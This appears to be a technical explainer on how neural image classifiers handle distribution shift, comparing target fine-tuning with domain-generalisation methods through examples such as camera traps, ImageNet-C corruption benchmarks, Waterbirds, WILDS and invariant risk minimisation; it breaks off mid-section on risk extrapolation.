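# Fine-Tuning or Generalisation Methods for Neural Classifiers That Meet Changed Conditions in Deployment

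## What are the two ways of preparing a classifier for changed conditions?

A neural classifier is a network of simple numerical units that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Training sets its weights, the numbers that govern its outputs, by comparing those outputs with labels that people have given to a collection of examples. A classifier already trained this way is *pre-trained*, and its weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. This approach relies on new inputs resembling the training examples. Outside the laboratory, inputs often stop resembling them, and accuracy then tends to fall.

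Engineers can train the classifier beforehand to generalise, which means to keep working in conditions absent from its training data. Alternatively, they can wait for the new conditions, gather examples there and *fine-tune* the classifier, which means continuing its training from its existing weights.

Wildlife cameras are a good running example. Ecologists set up motion-triggered cameras, known as camera traps, at remote sites, and a small neural network sorts the photographs by species. Suppose a team has trained the network on pictures from several dry grassland sites. Then fog makes the pictures pale and blurry. The team moves a camera to a river bank, where the light and the plants behind the animals are different. Finally, the camera photographs an animal whose species is not on the network's list of classes.

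Changed conditions can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, and the size of the loss varies. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps* (Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a compact image network trained on photographs from 154 camera locations in the Serengeti. The network correctly classified 78.8% of new photographs from those locations, but 66.4%, 19.3% and 66.3% of photographs from three locations absent from training. Accuracy also fell over time at one of these three locations, from 80.6% in the first third of its record to 52.1% in the last, even when the training data included the start of all three locations' records.

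### Which part of the distribution changes

*Source data* are the data a classifier trained on before deployment, and *target data* come from the conditions in which people use it. Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a particular picture together with a particular species. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any difference between the two joint distributions:

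$$p_{\text{source}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{target}}(x,y)$$

The usual name today is *distribution shift*. The definition is very broad, and it becomes useful only once the joint distribution is split into parts. There are two standard ways of doing this:

$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The first form starts from a picture and gives the probability of each species. The second starts from how common each species is and gives the probability of each picture of it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues base the choice on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In credit card fraud, a customer's behaviour determines the label, so the first form fits. In medicine, a disease produces the symptoms, so the second fits. The second also fits camera traps, because the animal causes the picture.

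Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, sort shifts into three levels according to where in the chain from pixels to labels the change occurs. To place the first two in the joint distribution it helps to add a subtype s, for instance the kind of antelope within the class "antelope":

$$p(x,y) = \sum_s p(x\mid s,y)\,p(s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

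In an *input-level shift* the term p(x | s, y) changes. For example, the same gazelle stands in the same place, but fog has altered the pixels. Lee and colleagues model a simple version as x_target = A x_source, where A is an invertible matrix and the label is unchanged. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur fit this model, but pixelation does not, because it destroys information and so cannot be inverted.

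In a *feature-level shift*, the term p(s | y) changes. The classes keep their names, but the mixture within them changes. In one dataset that Lee and colleagues use, the class "vegetables" contains different vegetables in the source and the target. At the river bank, the class "antelope" might now be mostly waterbuck instead of mostly gazelle.

An *output-level shift* changes how features map to labels. Lee and colleagues construct an extreme case from ten classes numbered 0 to 9 by replacing every label y with 9 − y. This leaves the pictures, and so p(x), unchanged, but changes p(y | x) for every picture. A more natural case is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the source data but not everywhere. Suppose that nine in ten source photographs containing open water showed a hippopotamus, but only two in ten do at the new site, because zebra come there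 to drink. Someone looking at the whole picture would still name the animal correctly, so p(y | x) need not have changed. But p(hippopotamus | water) has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2, so water is now a misleading feature for a classifier that relied on it.

The species that the camera photographs may also become rarer or more common, which changes only p(y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this *prior probability shift*. It can change the right answer even if each species looks the same as before. Suppose a hyena is twice as likely as a jackal to produce a certain blurred shape. If the two species are equally common, the probability that the shape is a hyena is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, but if jackals are four times as common, it is 2/(2 + 4), or one third.

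The new species is a harder case. Its probability is zero in the source and positive in the target, and the network has no output for it. The network therefore misclassifies every photograph of the species, and someone has to change the list of classes to fix this.

Real moves usually combine these kinds of change. At the river bank, the light, the kinds of antelope, what appears alongside open water and the species frequencies all change at once. Lee and colleagues classify natural datasets by their dominant change. They treat tissue images from different hospitals as close to an input-level shift because the lighting differs, and satellite images from different regions as close to a feature-level shift because the shape and spacing of buildings differ.

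The terms "data shift" and "context shift" have no fixed technical meaning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained in 2012 that the field lacked a standard vocabulary, and "context" has since gained several meanings. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses "context shift" for a changed background, such as a land bird photographed at the waterfront. *Chorus* (2025) also uses it for a body-worn sensor that moves from the wrist to the upper arm or the belt. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates "contextual shift" with a self-driving car that takes a tunnel because its planned bridge is closed. *On-Device Domain Generalization* (2022) connects contextual shifts with changes of background, image style, viewpoint and pose, some of which other authors would class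 as changes of appearance.

From here on, *data shift* means a change in how inputs look, such as fog, snow, blur or a different sensor. *Context shift* means a change in the surroundings or the task, such as new backgrounds, a new site or a changed set of classes. These two terms do not correspond directly to the three levels. Fog is a data shift at the input level, but a new site is a context shift that can involve all three levels.

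### Generalising in advance

Before the camera reaches the river, its owners have only source data. *Plain training*, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all of it and looks for the classifier f with the lowest average error:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of source examples and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. This average does not depend on the target distribution. A *generalisation method* is meant to compensate for that by using an assumption about what stays the same across settings, and it usually needs source data from several identifiable settings, called environments or domains.

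*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with shifts taken from real applications, defines the problem formally. Each environment d has its own distribution P_d, the source data are a weighted mixture of some of these distributions, and the test environments are not in the mixture. In its camera-trap dataset of 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, each camera is one environment, and the test cameras are different from the training cameras. *WILDS* separates this problem from *subpopulation shift*, in which every test environment also occurs in training but in different proportions, and the usual target is accuracy on the environment where the classifier does worst.

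Generalisation methods look for patterns common to all the source cameras, such as a zebra's stripes, in the hope that these will also hold at the next camera. Patterns peculiar to a few cameras, such as the track behind the zebra, may not. Causal, gradient-based, meta-learning and representation-learning methods search for the common patterns in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that, without data from the test environment, a method must assume that some statistical regularity carries over, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume. If the assumption is false at the river bank, the source data will not reveal it.

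### Two meanings of fine-tuning

"Fine-tuning" refers to two procedures, and only one of them uses labels from the new conditions.

*Target fine-tuning* does. In the set-up of Lee and colleagues, a network first trains on a large source dataset, for example 50,000 clean images, and then trains further on a small labelled target set, for example 1,000 images with the same kind of corruption. With m labelled target examples, the second stage starts from the source-trained weights and minimises

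$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j^{\text{target}}),\,y_j^{\text{target}}\big)$$

over the weights θ, or over some of them. The starting point matters because m is small. A thousand photographs would rarely be enough to train the network from nothing, but they may be enough to correct it.

*Source fine-tuning* adapts a general-purpose network to the task using only source data, then applies it to shifted data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses fine-tuning in this sense. In one of its examples, a network is pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network reaches 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82% on STL, a separate image collection whose labels were not used in training. Because source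 fine-tuning adapts the network with source data alone, it is a form of preparing in advance.

Fine-tuning on source data and fine-tuning on target data often occur in the same experiment. Most networks in the study by Lee and colleagues start from ImageNet, then train on the source data, then on the target data. They call the middle stage pre-training, but Kumar and colleagues would call it fine-tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tune an ImageNet network on source data for every generalisation method they compare, in all but their two handwritten-digit tasks. Fine-tuning therefore contrasts with generalisation only if it uses target data.

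Some methods lie between the two extremes and use target inputs without labels. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs together. *Test-time adaptation* updates a classifier while it is in use. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defines a strict version that needs only the trained network and the incoming unlabelled data, without access to the source data. The table shows what each approach may use.

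| Approach | Several source environments | Unlabelled target inputs | Labelled target examples | Target data for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Pooled, if present | No | No | No |
| Generalisation method | Usually needed | No | No | No, in a fair test |
| Source fine-tuning | Optional | No | No | No, in a fair test |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Optional | Yes, during training | No | Unlabelled only |
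| Test-time adaptation | Not needed after training | Yes, during use | No | Unlabelled only |
| Target fine-tuning | Not needed after pre-training | Yes | Yes | Usually, with labels |

The last column is easy to overlook, but every training method has settings to choose, such as the size of each weight update or when to stop, and a good choice can raise accuracy by several points. Lee and colleagues choose theirs by accuracy on held-out target examples, which is legitimate when the method may use target labels anyway. A generalisation method tuned this way uses information about the target that it is not supposed to have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this *oracle* selection. They do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark, and they warn against comparing its results with baselines tuned without it. Their alternatives choose settings using held-out source data instead, either part of each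 source environment or one whole environment at a time.

A method's name does not always show which row it belongs in. The camera-trap system built by Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues "fine-tunes" on site, but it makes its training images by pasting animals from the source photographs onto current backgrounds. It needs inputs from the target site, but no labelled photographs of animals there.

### The claim, and why it is hard to judge

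*Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (Millar, Haddadi and Madhavapeddy, May 2025), a survey of neural networks on small battery-powered devices, compares the two approaches in one sentence. After describing fog, snow, rain, defocus and changed sets of classes, and listing families of generalisation methods, it states that "explicit fine-tuning commonly outperforms generalization" against data and context shifts in real-world evaluations. It does not define either kind of shift. The sentence summarises other people's work, with five citations, and leads into a discussion of how a small device might be able to run fine-tuning at all.

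Lee and colleagues similarly write that a small labelled target set can give much better results than generalisation or unsupervised adaptation, and *Towards Low-Energy Adaptive Personalization for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2024) also reports that fine-tuning can outperform both. This is plausible because a few hundred labelled photographs from the river bank give direct evidence of what changed there, whereas a generalisation method has to rely on assumptions about the change.

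The two approaches are hard to compare fairly because fine-tuning uses labels from the deployment site. Suppose that a generalisation method scores 70% at the river and that a plainly trained network, fine-tuned on 500 labelled river photographs, scores 85%. The 15-point gap reflects both the difference in training procedure and the effect of the 500 labels. In the extreme case the comparison is meaningless, because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark, someone with unrestricted access to test data could simply train on it. A more informative experiment would fine-tune the generalisation method's network on the same 500 labels, since a team can use both approaches in turn. Another would spend the labelling budget on photographs from more source sites and test whether that helps as much.

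Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues tested five sizes of one network family before and after fine-tuning on samples from a new location or period, and accuracy rose substantially at every size. They compared each fine-tuned network with the same network before fine-tuning, so their results show that fine-tuning helps, but not that it beats training a network to generalise. Two of the studies that Millar and colleagues cite also do not directly compare fine-tuning on target data with generalisation. Kumar and colleagues fine-tune on source data, and *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studies how to do well on the test distribution with access only to the training distribution.

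Labelled photographs also take time and money to collect. Animals rarely pass a camera, and a person has to check each picture. Rastikerdar, Guan and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.15 million for field visits and data retrieval in a typical monitoring programme. A network prepared in advance can classify the first foggy photograph, while target fine-tuning must wait until somebody has collected and labelled enough of them, and by then conditions may have changed again. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) follows 546 camera traps, updating models on past photographs and testing them on later ones. Large pre-trained biology models did poorly at many sites from the start, which supports adapting to each site. Yet simple updating sometimes made accuracy lower than not updating at all.

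## How much accuracy do fog, snow, blur and new surroundings cost?

When a team moves a camera trap to a foggy river bank, several things change at once, so the team cannot tell from the fall in accuracy how much the fog contributed. To isolate a cause, researchers change one property of a standard set of test photographs and run the same network on both versions. The labels stay the same, so the difference in accuracy comes from that change.

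### A standard test for fog, snow and blur

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 computer-generated corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
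- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, and they supply four others, such as speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for choosing settings. Researchers who follow these rules use no target data of any kind.

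Heavy fog hides an object more than a brighter exposure does, so raw errors are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Let E be the percentage of wrong answers by network f on corruption c at severity s. The *corruption error* is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

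and its average over the 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*. Lower values are better.

Fog lowers the accuracy of ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network that many experiments still use, from about 76% to 46%, a loss of 30 points. Its error on clean pictures is 23.9%. Its corruption error for fog is 66%, which means that its error on foggy pictures, averaged over the five severities, is 66% of AlexNet's. AlexNet's average error is 81.9%, so ResNet-50's is 0.66 × 81.9%, or about 54%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

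| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's average error | Accuracy ResNet-50 loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.7% | 78% | 68% | 44 points |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75% | 62% | 38 points |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 62% | 38 points |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% | 30 points |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% | 8 points |

Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's accuracy averages about 39%.

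A network can have a low corruption error because it makes few errors on any picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore measure the decline in accuracy by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's figure. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so the *relative corruption error* of ResNet-50 for fog is (54.1 − 23.9)/(81.9 − 43.5), or 79%. The average over all the corruptions is 105%, so ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet did. By this measure, progress between the two networks raised accuracy in general but did not make it less sensitive to corruption.

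### What blur and fog do to local image statistics

The first layers of a network like ResNet-50 slide small filters across the picture. Many of these filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, which mark edges and textures. Suppose a row of pixels crossing the edge of a dark animal has brightness values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right gives 150 at the edge and zero elsewhere.

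Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Averaging each pixel equally with its two neighbours turns the row into 50, 50, 100, 150, 200, 200. The filter's strongest response falls from 150 to 50, and it responds in three places instead of one. Blur affects fine patterns most, so it merges the stripes of a distant zebra but leaves the brightness of a broad grey flank unchanged.

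A simple model of fog mixes every pixel x with a pale value w:

$$x' = (1-t)\,x + t\,w$$

With t = 0.6 and w = 220, the dark pixels rise from 50 to 152 and the bright ones from 200 to 212. The edge is still sharp, but the step across it shrinks from 150 to 60. The average brightness also rises, from 125 to 182, whereas blur leaves it unchanged. The later layers' weights suit the response strengths of clear photographs, so weaker responses can lead to the wrong class even when a person would still recognise the animal.

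Stretching a picture's contrast easily undoes fog only if the fog is uniform. Real fog thickens with distance, and the fog in ImageNet-C is patchy and different in every picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich briefly fine-tuned ResNet-50 on clean images whose contrast had been evened out region by region, but its mean corruption error fell only from 76.7% to 74.5%. Training on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures repainted in other styles, which makes texture a less reliable clue, lowered the error more, to 69.3%. A noise-removal filter raised it to 82.1%, probably because the filter also erased fine detail from pictures that had no noise. These results fit the view that much of the damage comes through fine texture.

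### Newer networks and LAION-C

The 2019 figures are out of date. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) evaluated 58 image networks and found that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed close to or above 60%. Recent large networks lost little accuracy even as the corruptions became more severe.

Li and colleagues doubt that these scores measure generalisation to unseen conditions. Many large networks now train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and the researchers easily found blurred, noisy and snowy pictures in one such collection, LAION. Fog is part of the source data for a network trained on LAION, so a good score on foggy test pictures may show only that the network has trained on fog.

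Their replacement test, LAION-C, uses six distortions so artificial that they should be very rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs with matching colours. Another redraws it in short vertical strokes, and a third scatters hundreds of small patches from other photographs over it. The others are digital glitches, overlapping geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The test again has five severity levels, but only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take it too.

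Accuracy again fell sharply on the new distortions. One large network, pre-trained on LAION pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly but only 57.3% of the distorted ones. On the distorted pictures, the best network scored 67.5%, the best of 19 human participants scored 55.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Guessing would give about 6%. Large networks therefore coped better with distortions they had probably never seen before, so familiarity with fog and blur cannot fully explain their progress.

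At the highest severity, the scattered patches cover about 92% of the object, yet some networks still identify it. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks use the small bits of background that are still visible. That strategy would fail in new surroundings where the background is misleading.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the large network on more than 336,000 labelled ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Accuracy on the vertical strokes rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and on the mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%. The distorted pictures must retain most of the information needed to classify them. Few teams in the field could collect that many labelled examples of a new condition, so these results are an upper bound on what fine-tuning would usually achieve.

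### What synthetic corruptions leave out

Corruptions like those in ImageNet-C change the pixels of a photograph but not the scene. Synthetic snow falls in front of an antelope but doesn't whiten the ground or settle on the animal's back, as real snow does. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C also has no rotations, shifts of position or objects that block the view, all of which are common.

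Early evidence on whether synthetic tests predict real performance was mixed. Koh and colleagues cite *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and others, in which training with artificial blur improved accuracy on real blurry photographs. But *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) describes a broader study by Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic changes only weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

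Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to combine realism with control in *CNS-Bench*. They used an image generator to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, then strengthened one condition in small steps while keeping the scene's layout roughly the same. The 14 conditions are eight styles, such as cartoon and painting, and six kinds of weather: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The published set has about 192,000 pictures.

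Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their accuracy ranking can change as a shift grows stronger. For the painting-style shift, a standard vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) did better than competing models at low strength and worse at high strength. For the cartoon-style shift, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. Choosing a network by its average accuracy across severities can therefore lead to the wrong choice for a site where the fog is always thick.

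They also recorded each picture's *failure point*, the lowest strength of a change at which a classifier gets the picture wrong. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, whereas many occurred at about the same strength of the cartoon style, so a small increase there could cause a sudden loss of accuracy.

Whether fog or snow lowers accuracy more depends on how the test produces them. In ImageNet-C, snow lowers ResNet-50's accuracy more than fog does. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs of ten classes and tested it on generated weather. Accuracy stayed near 95% under mild conditions, but fog caused the largest drop as conditions became more severe. They suggest this is because fog can hide much of the object. The two tests differ in their classes, training data and severity scales, so neither ranking shows which is worse in practice.

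About 1% of the generated images in CNS-Bench do not show the intended class, and the generator may change other things along with the weather. The same ResNet-50 scored lower on real bad-weather photographs than on the generated ones. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to differences in image quality, size and noise in the real set, but the generated weather may also be too easy.

### Unusual poses, rooms and backgrounds

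Context shifts need a different kind of test because a simple filter cannot add an unfamiliar room to a photograph. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then showed the person how to place the object, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The resulting 50,000 pictures cover 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

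Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, counting only the classes the two datasets share. Barbu and colleagues put human accuracy at around 95%. They also found that ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the object's rotation and 15 for the camera angle.

Those gaps probably overstate the effects. Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged over classes, which produces a gap even when a factor has no effect. With about 40 photographs per class in each room and an overall accuracy of 29%, chance alone could put the best room up to about 15 points above the worst. This analysis is therefore weak evidence that rooms cause much of the accuracy loss on ObjectNet, though the total loss is not in doubt.

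ObjectNet pictures often include several objects, while ImageNet pictures usually show one close up, and Borji identified this as another contributor to the gap in accuracy. When Borji cropped each picture to a box around the labelled object, accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results on whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Cropping removes clutter and background and also makes the object larger, so we can't tell which of these caused the errors. Even after cropping, accuracy remained far below that on ImageNet.

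A few labelled examples recovered part of the loss. Barbu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight labelled pictures per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. They report that on 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. Random placement leaves fewer regularities for a network to learn from a few examples.

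Waterbirds, a dataset introduced by Sagawa and colleagues in 2020, isolates the effect of the background. Its two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, appear against either water or land. Most training pictures show a bird in its usual habitat, while the test set includes all four combinations. Researchers often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination the classifier gets wrong most often, because a high average can hide failure on a rare combination.

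In a stricter version, Waterbirds-100, every training picture shows the bird against its usual habitat. Setpal and Liu's *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* reports that a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these pictures classified 98.7% of birds correctly on their usual background and 41.7% on the opposite one, which is worse than random guessing. Setpal and Liu estimate that the background accounted for 46% of the influence on the model's predictions. Relying on the background carried no penalty in training because it always indicated the right answer.

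Their remedy changes the training penalty. The network's preference for one class over another can be split into contributions from the cells of a coarse grid over the picture. Ordinary training rewards any cell that favours the correct class, including cells that show only water. The new penalty uses a mask that marks the bird to push the contribution of every other cell towards zero. The network needs these masks only during training, and rough ones from an existing segmentation program are good enough.

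Accuracy on the opposite background rose to 73.3%, or 79.1% with a finer grid, without any target data. Accuracy on the usual background fell to about 94%, because the network could no longer use a cue that was reliable there. The method works only for convolutional networks, which preserve each feature's position in the picture.

Waterbirds-100 is an extreme case, since every training picture follows the same link between bird and background. Setpal and Liu also trained networks on ImageNet, where backgrounds vary more, and tested them on pictures with replaced backgrounds. Accuracy fell much less there, from 82.9% to 74.8%, and the new penalty raised the 74.8% by only one or two points.

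### Hospitals, satellites and camera traps

In three datasets from the *WILDS* collection, appearance and surroundings often change together.

Camelyon17 consists of 96-by-96-pixel microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the classifier must decide whether each image contains tumour. The images come from five hospitals, and Koh and colleagues cite evidence that differences in staining are the main source of variation between the hospitals. Camelyon17 is the closest of the three to a pure data shift.

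In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the classifier assigns satellite images to 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions, so good results in the Americas cannot offset poor results in Africa.

iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset, covers 182 species. Light, vegetation, camera angle and the frequency of each species all vary between cameras. Its score, macro F1, combines two quantities for each species: the share of the classifier's reports of that species that are right, and the share of its actual appearances that the classifier finds. The average gives every species equal weight, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

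*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists the sizes of the official splits. The last two columns give the results Koh and colleagues got with plain training when they introduced the benchmark.

| Dataset | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 302,436 from 3 hospitals | 34,904 from 1 hospital | 85,054 from 1 hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
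| FMoW | 76,863 from 11 years | 19,915 from 3 years | 22,108 from 2 years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| iWildCam | 129,809 from 243 cameras | 14,961 from 32 cameras | 42,791 from 48 cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |

The validation images come from environments that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Koh and colleagues used the labels on these images to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. A method tuned this way has labelled examples from one additional hospital, though no information about the test hospital.

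In the two score columns, "without the shift" has more than one meaning. For Camelyon17 and iWildCam, Koh and colleagues tested the network on new images from the training hospitals or cameras. If the test hospital's slides are simply harder to read, the gap between the two scores includes errors that the shift did not cause. The risk is smaller for iWildCam, because its hundreds of cameras are split at random between training and testing. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, and its shifted score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a difference of a few points between two methods on this dataset may mean little.

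For FMoW, Koh and colleagues kept the test period fixed and trained a second network on a mixture that included labelled images from the later years. Its accuracy in the worst region was 48.6%, 16 points higher than the first network's 32.3%. The first network therefore did worse because it lacked labelled examples from the later years, not because those images were too difficult to classify.

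## How do causal, gradient-based, meta-learning and representation-learning methods work?

One small artificial problem shows many of the differences between causal, gradient-based, meta-learning and representation-learning methods.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the problem from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green to match its label, with a share of deliberate mismatches: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Three simple rules then have these accuracies:

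| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Do the opposite of the colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |

Plain training pools the two training environments. If they are equally large, colour indicates the right class in 85% of the pictures. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or 21.25%, of all pictures, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75, or 11.25%. When the two disagree, colour is therefore right about 65% of the time, so the rule with the lowest training error always follows colour. That rule is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test.

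A team with enough labelled examples from the test environment could fine-tune the classifier to reverse the colour rule. Colour predicts the wrong label there nine times out of ten, so the reversed rule would reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the shape rule. But if the colours later go back to matching the labels 90% of the time, the fine-tuned classifier falls to 10%, while the shape rule still scores 75%.

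### Invariant risk minimisation

A *representation* is the set of features that a network computes from a picture before its last layer uses them to choose a class. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) assumes that for some useful representation, the same final classifier is best in every environment. The idea comes from the study of causation. An outcome often keeps the same relation to its causes when other parts of a system change, whereas its relation to its effects may vary. In the coloured digits, the shape helps determine the label, which helps determine the colour.

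Write Φ for the representation, w for the final classifier and R^e for the average loss in environment e. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

Colour fails the condition because the right confidence in it is 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape passes because the right confidence in it is 75% in both.

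Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here Φ is the whole network, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. If the derivative with respect to w is zero, scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. λ controls how strongly training enforces this condition. Each training step computes the loss and the squared derivative separately for each environment, adds them up and updates the network's weights as usual.

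*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) introduced a two-number version of the problem in which the penalty is easy to calculate. The label y, the shape x₁ and the colour x₂ are each +1 or −1, and the loss for a prediction f is (f − y)²/2. For a colour-only predictor, f = b·x₂, the derivative is b² − 0.8b in the first environment and b² − 0.6b in the second. Only b = 0 makes both derivatives zero. The compromise b = 0.7 is too small for the first environment and too large for the second. The shape-only predictor f = 0.5·x₁ has a derivative of zero in both.

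| Predictor | Loss, environment 1 | Loss, environment 2 | Derivatives | Total penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.185 | 0.325 | −0.07 and +0.07 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The colour predictor has the lower total loss, 0.51 against 0.75. The shape predictor has the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.24/0.0098, or about 24.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the real pictures. Plain training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0% in the test environment. But Kamath and colleagues point out that the original researchers chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, and chose those for plain training arbitrarily. According to *Fishr* (2021), the search covered 50 random combinations of settings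 and arrived at a λ of about 91,257. When researchers chose settings using source data alone, IRM and plain training both averaged about 52% on a benchmark version of the coloured digits.

IRM can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength varies between source environments. In Waterbirds-100, where every training bird appears on its usual background, IRM's penalty cannot distinguish bird from background. IRM also helps little against a pure data shift. If fog changes which pictures occur but not the right label for any given picture, a classifier that uses the whole picture already meets IRM's condition.

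### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) starts from the assumption that future environments will differ in the same ways as the source environments, but perhaps by more. Its method, REx, extends the observed trend in the losses. One version minimises the worst weighted sum of the environments' losses:

$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_e\lambda_e R_e(\theta)$$

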